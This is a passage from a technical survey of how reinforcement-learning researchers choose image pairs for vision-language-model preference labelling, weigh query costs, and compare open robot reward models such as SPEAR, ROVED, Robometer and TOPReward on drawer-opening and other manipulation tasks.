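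If the VLM abstains on a share *a* of the pairs, each usable label takes 1/(1 − *a*) queries on average. In the SPEAR experiments, the VLM abstained on 55.5% of random pairs from a drawer-opening task, so each label took 2.25 queries. Avoiding every abstention would cut the number of queries by the share *a*, which is 55.5% in this case but only 3% on the drawer-opening data used to test PLARE. Labelling a few hundred random pairs is enough to estimate the possible reduction for a new task.

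### Choosing the pairs the network is unsure about

The usual selection rule is older than VLM rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on comparisons made by people, whose time was scarce. They trained three reward networks on different random samples of the labels and drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. Each network predicted which clip the person would prefer, and the person judged the pairs on which the predictions varied most:

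disagreement = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)²

Here n is the number of networks, Pᵢ is the probability that network i assigns to the second clip being better, and P̄ is the average of those probabilities.

Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for a pair of half-open drawers, a disagreement of 0.082. For a shut drawer and a fully open one, they give 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, a disagreement below 0.0001. The program sends the first pair because the networks disagree more about it. Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than random choice.

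A more careful rule uses the expected information gain:

gain = H(P̄) − average of H(Pᵢ)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when p = 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. If two networks both give a pair a probability of 0.5, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, because no answer would favour one network over the other. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but H for each network is only 0.29. The gain is then 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, because the answer will show which network is wrong.

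*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) used this formula to choose questions for people. The second term lowers the score of pairs that the person would find hard to choose between. The paper's example is a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. A rule that only tries to halve the range would ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which look the same. In tests with 15 people on simulators and 12 on a real robot, participants found the information-gain questions easier than those from a rule of that kind.

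Bıyık and colleagues also showed when to stop querying. Their program subtracts the cost of each query from its expected information gain, and stops once the best remaining query scores below zero. A version of this could suit an expensive VLM, although someone would have to set a dollar value for each bit of information.

### Why a VLM often can't answer the most uncertain pairs

Choosing pairs by how much the networks disagree tends to select clips that are almost equally good. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a simplified case in which every network's score for every clip has a random error of the same size. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, so errors change the prediction most there. For example, if the networks' estimates of the difference between two scores are off by up to 0.5 in either direction, their predictions range from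 0.38 to 0.62 when the clips are equally good, but only from 0.92 to 0.97 when the true difference is 3.

Real networks also make larger errors on unfamiliar images, so a pair can be uncertain without being a near-tie. But near-ties are common enough to be a problem, even for people. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants judged around 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable.

Wu and colleagues measured the same problem in VLMs while developing SPEAR. They tested five open models with 8 to 78 billion parameters on pairs of images from successful demonstrations, using a prompt that encouraged cautious answers. The table shows averages across the five models.

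| Frames between the images | Abstentions, all tasks | Label accuracy, all tasks | Abstentions, drawer opening | Label accuracy, drawer opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 61.6% | 79.6% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 49.2% | 91.3% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 29.5% | 100% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 11.6% | 99.4% |

The drawer columns show the trend more reliably than the all-task averages, because the averages cover four tasks in each of the first three rows, three in the next and two in the last. On the drawer task, 100 queries about images at most five frames apart give about 24 correct labels and 15 wrong ones. When the images are more than 30 frames apart, 100 queries give about 88 correct labels and at most one wrong one.

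A program can't choose pairs by the time between images alone. Images far apart in time also differ in progress in a successful demonstration, but in a failed attempt to open a drawer, two images 50 frames apart may both show it shut.

Information gain doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the program estimates both terms from the reward networks. Two networks can confidently disagree about a pair of images that look identical to the VLM. The formula also doesn't account for the VLM abstaining.

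Choosing uncertain pairs can fail with a VLM, even though it worked in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021). In that study, which used a simulated four-legged robot, the rule worked better than choosing at random, despite producing more ties. The labeller was a program that read the true reward, and each tie became a label that taught the network to score the two clips equally. Methods based on VLMs, by contrast, usually discard abstentions, and a VLM's answers about very similar images are often wrong.

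### Predicting whether the VLM will answer

SPEAR, published in October 2026, trains a small network, the selector, to predict abstentions. Every 10,000 steps, the program chooses 40 pairs in four stages:

1. It takes the vectors that the VLM's image encoder produces for the two images and measures how much they differ. It also compares small patches of the images, to catch details such as a slightly open gripper.
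2. The selector turns these measurements into D, the probability that the VLM will answer. It learns from the VLM's earlier answers and abstentions, so an abstention has some use even though it gives no label. The program regularly adjusts D so that it matches how often the VLM has recently answered.
3. The program multiplies D by the expected information gain to get a score for each pair.
4. It picks 40 high-scoring pairs that differ from one another. The 40 highest scores might all belong to nearly the same comparison.

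Some invented numbers show how the product works:

| Pair of images | Information gain | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut; drawer open by a millimetre | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Drawer a third open; drawer half open | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Drawer shut; drawer fully open | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The first pair has the highest information gain and the third has the highest D, but the second has the highest product of the two. The VLM can judge this pair, and the reward network can learn from it. S-EPOA used a similar product two years earlier, but it multiplied the disagreement by an estimated difference in performance, whereas SPEAR learns directly from the VLM's responses.

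The selector's predictions are useful but far from perfect. Their mean squared error was 0.151, whereas always predicting a 50% chance of an answer would give 0.25. Removing the comparison of small patches raised the error only to 0.154, so a simpler selector that uses only the whole-image vectors might work almost as well.

Wu and colleagues compared four selection rules on drawer opening. The table gives success rates halfway through training and at the end, with standard deviations for the final rates.

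| Selection rule | Halfway | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% | 14.0% ± 15.9 |
| Uncertainty only | 3.3% | 21.0% ± 19.0 |
| Answerability only (D) | 21.9% | 69.7% ± 24.3 |
| Both | 58.4% | 80.7% ± 13.2 |

These runs used a simulated labeller instead of a VLM, because real queries were too slow for so many runs. It abstained and made mistakes at rates that depended on the true difference in reward between the two images, and these rates were fitted to those of the five VLMs. A real VLM's abstentions depend on what it can detect in the images, and may be harder to predict.

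Most of the improvement came from avoiding pairs that the labeller couldn't answer. Selecting for information gain as well as answerability changed the final result by less than the spread in the results. The difference was much larger halfway through, so information gain may mainly make learning faster. The comparison doesn't test the fourth stage, choosing varied pairs. In *B-Pref*, choosing pairs only for variety worked no better than choosing at random.

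*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a method for stored data, supports filtering by answerability first. It trains an embedding that places clips far apart if the labeller can tell them apart. It then filters out pairs that are close together in the embedding, which are probably too similar, and chooses among the rest by disagreement. The labeller was again simulated, and it skipped close pairs. On drawer opening, CLARIFY reached 83.5%, and OPRL, an earlier method that chooses by disagreement, reached 72.7%. With a labeller that skipped more pairs, the figures were 78.6% and 46.5%.

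### What the selector saves

SPEAR used a real VLM, the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3, to compare how many queries the two methods needed before the agent could open the drawer 30% of the time. Neither method used the warm-up reward from the full version of SPEAR.

| | RL-VLM-F (random pairs) | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Usable labels | 729 | 676 |
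| Time per query | 29.9 s | 31.4 s |
| Selector training per 40 queries | None | 114.5 s |
| Total time | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

Both methods needed about 700 usable labels. At the abstention rate for random pairs, SPEAR would have needed about 1,520 queries to get its 676 labels. Fewer abstentions therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the 680 queries it saved, and needing slightly fewer labels accounts for the rest.

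Queries took up nearly all of the reported time. Multiplying the number of queries by the time per query gives 13.6 hours for RL-VLM-F and 8.4 for SPEAR, and training the selector accounts for SPEAR's other 0.8 hours. The totals therefore don't include simulating the robot or training its policy, so the full runs took longer.

The saving in money is small. At the frontier price assumed earlier, 680 single-call comparisons with reasoning cost about $18. On the cheap tier, they cost about 23 cents.

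Whether SPEAR saves time depends on how fast the VLM answers and whether the program sends queries together. If it sends them one at a time, SPEAR saves time only when each answer takes more than about 4 seconds, because otherwise training the selector takes longer than the queries it avoids. If the program sends each round's 40 queries together, SPEAR would be slower even at 30 seconds per answer. Its 24 rounds would take about 13 minutes, plus 46 minutes to train the selector, while the 41 rounds for random pairs would take about 20 minutes.

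SPEAR also reached 30% success after 240,000 environment steps instead of 410,000. This saves 28 minutes in a simulator running at 100 steps per second, which makes up for most of the selector's training time in the parallel case. On a robot taking one step per second, it would save about 47 hours.

Part of that advantage arises because both methods sent a fixed 40 pairs per round, and random selection produced fewer usable labels from them. Sending 63 random pairs per round would produce about as many usable labels as SPEAR's 40 chosen pairs, without a selector. On the cheap tier, the extra queries would cost less than a dollar over the whole run. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and the network might learn less from the random labels, but with a cheap or fast VLM it is worth trying before building a selector.

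### The rest of SPEAR's lead

Besides choosing pairs, the full version of SPEAR has the VLM write a rough reward program before training, using measurable quantities such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. The agent trains on this warm-up reward until it stops improving, then switches to the reward network. Afterwards, the program sometimes replaces the policy with random actions to keep the agent from settling into a narrow set of behaviours.

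The full method had the highest average success rate across six simulated tasks. The table shows that average and the four tasks with the largest differences.

| Method | Six-task average | Open drawer | Press button | Push ball | Open window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | 63.4% | 34.8% | 53.7% | 8.9% | 87.7% |
| PEBBLE | 51.4% | 10.0% | 41.2% | 91.0% | 5.3% |
| RL-VLM-F | 65.1% | 33.9% | 17.9% | 75.4% | 69.2% |
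| SPEAR | 88.9% | 86.4% | 67.0% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

Text2Reward trains the agent entirely on a reward program written by a model. It came within two points of RL-VLM-F without any reward queries during training, and it beat SPEAR at opening a window. But it almost never pushed the ball into the goal, so a reward program may work well on one task and be nearly useless on another.

PEBBLE chooses uncertain pairs, and its labels came from the simulator's true reward. Its average was still low, so accurate labels don't guarantee a good result.

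SPEAR's 24-point lead over RL-VLM-F therefore reflects the selector, the warm-up reward and the added exploration together. In another test with the simulated labeller, final success was 24.8% with neither exploration aid, 67.0% with only the warm-up reward, 73.6% with only the random actions and 88.3% with both. The selector and the exploration aids seem to depend on each other, since random selection also brought success down to 14.0%, and a good selector can't help much if every stored image shows a shut drawer.

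Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm from scratch, with an 8-billion-parameter open VLM running on a local computer. The program requested 20 comparisons every 500 steps.

| Task | Environment steps | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 18,200 | 720 |
| Open a window | 16,600 | 660 |
| Push a ball | 12,600 | 500 |

Each step took about a second, so the robot needed roughly four to six hours per task, not counting queries. Someone had to put the object back after every 50 steps. Even with a frontier model, 720 reasoned comparisons would cost only about $19 as single calls. The researchers report that all three policies converged, but they give no success rates and did not try random selection on the robot. The test therefore shows that the whole system can run on real hardware, but not how much the selector contributed.

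### Letting an embedding model label most pairs

Another way to make fewer expensive queries is to have a cheap model label every pair first. ROVED (Ghosh et al., March 2026) does this with an embedding model called LIV. LIV scores each image in two 50-step clips against the goal sentence, and the clip with the higher total is labelled as preferred. These labels are almost free but often wrong, so ROVED keeps or discards each one by comparing it with the reward network's prediction.

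Let p be the probability that the reward network gives to LIV's answer. The program calculates −ln p, which increases as the network's prediction disagrees more with that answer. Two thresholds on this value determine what happens to the label. The table uses 1 as the lower threshold.

| p | −ln p | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Keeps LIV's label |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | Treats the pair as uncertain and may send it to the expensive labeller |
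| 0.0005 | 7.6 | Reverses LIV's label |

The upper threshold is about 6.9, so the program reverses a label only if the reward network assigns it a probability below 1 in 1,000. The lower threshold varies during training. It includes an allowance for uncertainty that starts large and shrinks, because early on the reward network cannot yet reliably identify wrong labels.

Every 3,000 steps, the program draws 128 pairs of images and sends at most 32 uncertain ones to the expensive labeller. Its labels train the reward network and a few small layers added to LIV. These layers also learn from unlabelled images by predicting which action led from one image to the next. As LIV improves, more of its own labels become usable.

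Ghosh and colleagues first tested ROVED with a scripted labeller that reads the simulator's true reward. On eight simulated tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with fewer of these labels, about half as many on most tasks and 80% fewer on drawer opening. When they started with a version of LIV already adapted to a related task, the reduction rose to 75–90%. In one case, 2,500 labels gave the same performance as 25,000.

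A scripted labeller doesn't make the mistakes a VLM does, so a second test used Gemini 1.5 Pro on a few of the tasks. ROVED used 10,000 queries and matched or beat RL-VLM-F, which used 20,000. The 10,000 queries it saved would cost about $330 at the frontier price, and RL-VLM-F sends the same number in the whole example run.

RL-VLM-F may not need all 20,000 queries. Müller and Kudenko's results hint that it works nearly as well with half its usual number. If so, some of the saving attributed to ROVED would be available without using ROVED.

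An ablation of ROVED sent random pairs to the expensive labeller and left LIV's labels unfiltered. It did worse than full ROVED but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of expensive labels, so some of the benefit comes from LIV's extra labels rather than from selection. Because the ablation changed both selection and filtering, it can't separate their effects.

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes PrefVLM, an earlier version of ROVED. It uses the same two thresholds, but its expensive labels stand in for a person's. On five simulated tasks, PrefVLM matched PEBBLE with 1,000 of these labels instead of 2,000. When Ghosh and colleagues removed them and relied on filtering alone, the agents learned little. The reward network had learned from LIV's mistakes, so it couldn't detect them, and the filter made them worse.

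ROVED doesn't predict whether the VLM can answer. If LIV and the reward network disagree about two nearly identical clips, the VLM may well abstain. Developers could add SPEAR's selector at that point, but they would then have two extra models to train.

### Getting more labels from each query

A program can also show the VLM more than two images at a time. A ranking of four images contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of five contains ten. Katkuri and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, using randomly chosen images. They trained the reward network with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. If the VLM ranks A first, B second and C last, its probability is

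P(A, B, C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

The first fraction is the probability of choosing A from all three images, and the second is the probability of choosing B from the remaining two.

Each run lasted 100,000 steps and had 182 rounds of labelling. The table gives average success rates over five seeds.

| Method | Calls per run | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
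|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F, four pairs per round | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| One call per pair, four pairs per round | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Four rankings of four images per round | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| One ranking of three images per round | 182 | 49% | Not tested | Not tested |

Dropping RL-VLM-F's separate written comparison gave the clearest saving, halving the number of calls without an obvious loss. Ranking four images instead of two doubled the image tokens per call. For the same number of calls, it gave no clear gain because the results varied too much between seeds.

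With one ranking per round, the five runs ended with success rates of 0%, 15%, 65%, 80% and 85%. A researcher who needs a dependable result would probably have to repeat the run several times, which would use up much of the saving. At the cheap tier's prices, 728 short comparisons cost only a few cents, so there is little reason to risk an unreliable result.

### What easy pairs leave out

A selector that avoids difficult pairs misses some of the information the reward network needs. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that close decisions are necessary for recovering a person's preferences exactly. Easy pairs produce more reliable labels, but leave more reward functions consistent with those labels.

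Suppose a drawer counts as open only when it is pulled out by at least 20 centimetres. Comparing a shut drawer with one open by 20 centimetres is easy, but it doesn't show whether 20 is better than 18. If the selector never sends closer pairs, the reward network may give both positions almost the same score, and the agent may learn to stop at 18. Multiplying D by information gain helps, because the easiest pairs soon stop being informative, but it can't help with pairs for which D is close to zero.

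The selector trains only on pairs that the program has sent. If it wrongly predicts that the VLM can't judge a certain kind of image, the program may never collect the answers that would correct the mistake. Sending a few random pairs in every round, perhaps 4 of the 40, would reduce this risk at little cost. Those pairs would also show whether the abstention rate has changed as the agent improves.

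The evidence comes from a narrow set of tasks. SPEAR, ROVED, PrefVLM and the ranking experiments all used Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which one robot arm handles simple objects on a table. None of these simulated tests involved a cluttered room, a moving camera or soft objects such as cloth, and SPEAR's run on a real robot also used a fixed camera and rigid objects. The VLMs that labelled pairs for SPEAR and ROVED were open models or a 2024 version of Gemini. A 2026 frontier model may judge many of the pairs these models abstained on, and a selector would then have fewer abstentions to avoid.

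## Using a smaller open model in place of the frontier model

Researchers can make each query cheaper by running an open model on their own hardware. They then pay no fee per call and have no quota, and a small model often gives a short answer in less than half a second. A downloaded model also never changes, whereas a provider can retire a model halfway through a project. Researchers can also read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which paid interfaces may hide or restrict.

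In return, the researchers have to provide the graphics cards, and the model has to fit in their memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model and 156 GB for a 78-billion-parameter model. Very small models may also fail to answer in the form the program expects. Müller and Kudenko used versions with 16 and 8 billion parameters, each of which runs on one 40 GB A100, because these were the smallest that reliably ended with a usable label. This let them skip the second call that RL-VLM-F makes to get the label. Lower accuracy is usually a bigger drawback than either the hardware requirements or the formatting failures.

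### When an open model is cheaper

On rented hardware, each query costs

cost per query = hourly price of the hardware ÷ queries per hour

The open model is cheaper if this is below the API's price per query. Rental prices vary and change often, so it is useful to turn the formula round and work out the most that the hardware can cost:

break-even hourly price = API price per query × queries per hour

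Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, compares two images in 0.25 seconds on an RTX 3090, or 14,400 pairs an hour. At the late-2026 API prices assumed earlier, a short comparison of two 512 × 512 images costs $0.0073 on a frontier model and $0.000091 on the cheap tier. At that speed, renting the card costs less than the frontier model if the rent is below about $105 an hour, but less than the cheap tier only if it is below $1.31 an hour.

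The table repeats the calculation for slower models. The first three times come from tests by Chen and colleagues, who developed VLM-AR3L, and the last comes from SPEAR.

| Open model | Time per comparison | Break-even with cheap tier, short answer | Break-even with frontier, short answer | Break-even with frontier, reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.25 s | $1.31 per hour | $105 per hour | $387 per hour |
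| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.17 s | $0.28 | $22 | $83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.4 s | $0.03 | $2.50 | $9.30 |
| InternVL3-78B | About 30 s | $0.01 | $0.87 | $3.20 |

An open model can be expensive to run. At 30 seconds per query, the 78-billion-parameter model would cost less than a reasoning frontier model only on hardware that rents for under $3.20 an hour. Storing its weights at two bytes per parameter would take at least seven RTX 3090s, so each card would have to rent for less than 46 cents an hour. Lower precision would require fewer cards but might reduce accuracy.

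These times are for one query at a time. If a batch of eight queries took twice as long as a single query, the card would process four times as many queries per hour, and the break-even price would be four times as high.

Idle time raises the cost per comparison, because a rented card costs the same whether or not it is labelling. On the RL-VLM-F schedule, the example run needs 10,000 comparisons, which take Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 42 minutes. If the run lasts 24 hours and the card is reserved throughout, the card costs $12 at an assumed rate of 50 cents an hour. The same 10,000 short comparisons cost about $73 on a frontier model but 91 cents on the cheap tier.

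Researchers who already own an idle GPU pay only for electricity. An RTX 3090 draws up to about 350 watts, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour it uses about 5 cents of electricity an hour. A million comparisons would take nearly three days and cost less than $4, compared with $91 on the cheap tier.

For a run with few queries, an open model saves significant money only if the alternative is a frontier model. Whether it can replace the frontier model depends on its accuracy.

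### General-purpose models as labellers

Chen and colleagues tested two closed models and six open ones on the ten tasks used for VLM-AR3L, with 100 pairs of images per task. In half of the pairs, the second image was closer to the goal. The averages in the table are calculated from their results for each task.

| Model | Average label accuracy | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 82% | 70–91% |
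| GPT-4.1 nano (closed) | 68% | 60–81% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 67% | 52–90% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 63% | 53–79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63% | 50–76% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 59% | 50–85% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 53% | 32–69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51% | 50–54% |

Gemma 3 scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did so on five. Both models probably gave the same answer to every pair on those tasks. The test counts "no difference" as a vote against the second image, so a model that always abstained would also score 50%.

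Small models were sometimes more accurate than Gemini on individual tasks. Phi-3.5 was right 90% of the time on both milking a cow and shearing a sheep in Minecraft, compared with 78% and 80% for Gemini. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored 85% to Gemini's 82% on fighting a spider, and MiniCPM scored 73% to Gemini's 70% on carrying a glass of water. With only 100 pairs per task, gaps of three points could easily be due to chance.

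The table combines results from different prompts, which slightly inflates some models' scores. With a single prompt throughout, the highest averages are 79% for Gemini, 67% for MiniCPM and 66% for Phi-3.5.

Chen and colleagues also trained new agents with a different labeller. The next table compares label accuracy, measured with the prompt used for training, and agent success.

| Task | Gemini: labels | Gemini: agent | Phi-3.5: labels | Phi-3.5: agent | MiniCPM: labels | MiniCPM: agent |
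|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 91% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Straighten a rope | 82% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Carry a glass of water | 58% | 100% | 50% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Push a ball | 73% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Sweep a cube | 87% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 84% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Fight a spider | 82% | 85% | 63% | 83% | 53% | 52% |
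| Milk a cow | 78% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 72% | 43% |
| Shear a sheep | 80% | 70% | 90% | 53% | 72% | 33% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 52% | 66% | 37% | 53% | 19% |
| Average | 79% | 90% | 64% | 75% | 57% | 71% |

Replacing Gemini with an open model lowered average success by 15 to 19 points. Gemini, MiniCPM and Phi-3.5 all labelled well enough for straightening the rope, pushing the ball, sweeping the cube and opening the drawer. MiniCPM did much worse than Gemini on the Minecraft tasks. Phi-3.5 had the most accurate labels for milking and shearing, but its agents still did worse than Gemini's, so accuracy on 100 test pairs only roughly predicts agent performance.

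The drawer result is surprising, since Phi-3.5's labels were barely better than chance on the test pairs. The pairs sampled during training may have been easier. The success rates also come from the best checkpoints, which hides a good deal of instability.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and both closed and open models have improved since. The comparison still shows that open models of similar size can differ by 15 points or more, and that the largest isn't always the best.

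### Training an open model to judge robots

A small model can also improve with training on robot videos. Wu and colleagues trained their three Large Reward Models (LRMs), all based on Qwen3-VL-8B, without labelling any videos by hand. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and used each frame's position in time as the measure of task progress, so the task counted as 30% done at a frame 30% of the way through.

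They trained mainly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This takes much less memory than retraining the whole model. *RoboJev* (2026) describes another open model that judges robot success, also trained with LoRA, with its image encoder left unchanged.

The table compares the LRMs with the original Qwen3-VL-8B, using the same prompts. The last three rows give the success rate of a simulated policy after refinement with each reward. Its success rate before refinement was 55.6%.

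| Test | Original model | LRM |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of progress estimates | 0.378 | 0.302 |
| Progress estimates within 0.2 of the label | 42.0% | 50.6% |
| Rank correlation of comparisons | 0.257 | 0.296 |
| Accuracy of success labels | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| Policy refined with progress estimates | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Policy refined with comparisons | 53.3% | 56.6% |
| Policy refined with success labels | 57.6% | 57.0% |

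Training improved the progress estimates and the comparisons but made almost no difference to the success labels. A general-purpose model may already recognise a finished task about as well as this kind of training can teach it to. Time-based labels also give the model no examples of failed attempts, because every training video ends with the task done.

The progress estimates are still inaccurate in absolute terms. If the test frames are spread evenly over the 11 levels, always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27, lower than the LRM's. But a constant answer would be useless as a reward because it can't distinguish a shut drawer from an open one. The LRM's estimates are useful because they tend to rise as the task progresses.

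The effect was larger on real robots. Wu and colleagues also tried the original model as the scorer in the experiments where policies learned to imitate the better of 60 recorded attempts. Each success rate comes from 60 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Scored by original model | Scored by LRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
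| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

For the drawer, training on attempts chosen by the original model made the policy much worse. For the tissue, the original model did better than the LRM by only four trials out of 60. A tissue that has left its box is easy to see, which may be why both models did well. The LRM's main advantage was that it improved all four policies.

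### Robometer

LRMs learn mostly from recordings of successes, even though an agent in training usually fails. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter open model designed to learn from failures as well. Its training set has about a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people.

It is hard to say how far a failed attempt got at each moment, but easy to say that it was worse than a successful one. Robometer therefore learns to estimate progress from successful recordings and to predict which of two recordings did the task better. The researchers created these comparisons without new human labels in three ways:

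- They paired a success with a failure at the same task.
- They paired a recording that matched the instruction with one of a different task.
- They played part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work.

Liang and colleagues tested how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in recordings from laboratories that supplied no training data. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

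All three versions tracked progress through successful recordings almost equally well, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95, so a test that used only successes would not have shown the improvement.

Robometer reads each progress estimate from the model's internal state after a frame, which avoids the slow step of generating text. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time this saves for 7-billion-parameter models that judge chatbot answers about images. On one NVIDIA H20, models that wrote their judgments took 0.40 to 0.52 hours to complete a benchmark, and models that output a score directly took 0.22 to 0.27 hours. The best model of each kind had the same accuracy, 71.8%.

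In a real-robot experiment, Liang and colleagues used Robometer both to reward the policy and to decide when an episode had succeeded. After 10,000 steps, which took at most 45 minutes, success on a one-stage task had risen from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% using the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and rewarded the mistake. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each rate comes from 20 trials.

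A user can also adapt Robometer to a new setting. Liang and colleagues trained it further with LoRA on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, which raised its ranking score on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.79. With the same training, Qwen3-VL-4B, the general-purpose model Robometer is built on, reached only 0.07. Someone with a few thousand recordings would therefore do better to start from a robot reward model than from a general one. The researchers say one graphics card is enough for this training.

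*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes how another group ran Robometer on a server and rewarded the policy when the estimated probability of success passed 0.85. A high threshold rejects some real successes but lets through fewer false ones. Both reward models they tested were inaccurate on one of four sets of simulated tasks, and the policy improved least on that set.

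### Reading the answer from token probabilities

With access to a model's token probabilities, researchers can get a graded reward without any training. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show an open model the video so far, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task. They ask whether the statement is true and read the probability that the model's next word will be "True". The reward is

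r = ln P("True" | video so far, instruction)

Suppose this probability is 0.01 while the drawer is shut, 0.10 when the gripper grips the handle and 0.60 when the drawer is open. The reward then rises from −4.6 to −2.3 and then to −0.5. Written answers would probably be "False", "False" and "True", so they would not reward the progress made by gripping the handle.

TOPReward avoids asking the model to write a number, which small models do poorly. The TOPReward paper compares the method with GVL, which asks for a percentage for each shuffled frame, on successful recordings of 113 real tasks. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the rank correlation between the estimates and the order of the frames was 0.32 for GVL and 0.94 for TOPReward. The model evidently had much more information about the task than its written numbers showed.

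The reward also depends on the instruction. Pairing videos with instructions for other tasks lowered the average reward from −1.7 to −5.0. A method that only gave later frames higher scores would not have shown this drop.

TOPReward is sensitive to the form of the prompt. Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's message from the reply, but adding these markers lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average correlation from 0.95 to 0.50 on three groups of recordings. Google's interface requires this format, which may be why TOPReward did worse than GVL when both used Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.43 against 0.57). TOPReward therefore suits models run on one's own hardware, where the user controls the whole prompt.

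It also needs a separate pass through the model for every moment it scores, and each pass covers more of the video than the one before. Scoring 15 moments takes 15 passes, whereas GVL estimates progress for every frame in one call.

### Conflicting rankings

Wu and colleagues compared four open reward models by using each to refine the same policy with PPO, querying it every 10 steps. Their own LRM did best. Each of the other papers in the table also reports that its own method did best. A dash means the paper did not report a result for that model on that test.

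| Test | LRM | Robometer-4B | RoboReward-8B | TOPReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy success after refinement, from 55.6% (Wu and colleagues) | 58.9% | 57.4% | 53.4% | 51.1% |
| Ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts (Liang and colleagues) | – | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Progress on successful attempts (TOPReward researchers) | – | 0.86 | – | 0.94 |
| Separating successes from failures (TOPReward researchers) | – | 0.93 | – | 0.94 |

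The last row gives the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. TOPReward reached 0.965 on this measure with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

The results for TOPReward disagree most. Its developers report a correlation of 0.94 using Qwen3-VL-8B. Liang and colleagues used a model of the same family and size on different recordings of successful attempts and got 0.40. A difference in prompt format could explain much of the gap, since adding the chat markers has a similar effect. Differences in the videos and in how frames were sampled could also contribute. Either way, TOPReward is risky to use without testing because its performance depends on the setup.

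TOPReward may also have done poorly in Wu and colleagues' test because its raw reward has no lower limit, so a few cases where the model gives "True" a very low probability could produce large negative rewards and disrupt PPO. TOPReward rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 when plotting progress, but this requires the episode's highest and lowest scores, which aren't known until the episode ends.

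Each figure comes from one trained policy, as in Wu and colleagues' other simulations, and the 1.5-point gap between the LRM and Robometer is smaller than the variation between test seeds. These results are fairly good evidence that RoboReward and TOPReward did not help in that setting, but not that the LRM is better than Robometer.

A different task can also reverse the ranking of models. RoboReward lowered success in this simulation but worked well on a real robot when it gave one reward per episode. A researcher choosing among these models should test them on the intended robot and at the intended reward interval.

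### Open models against newer closed ones

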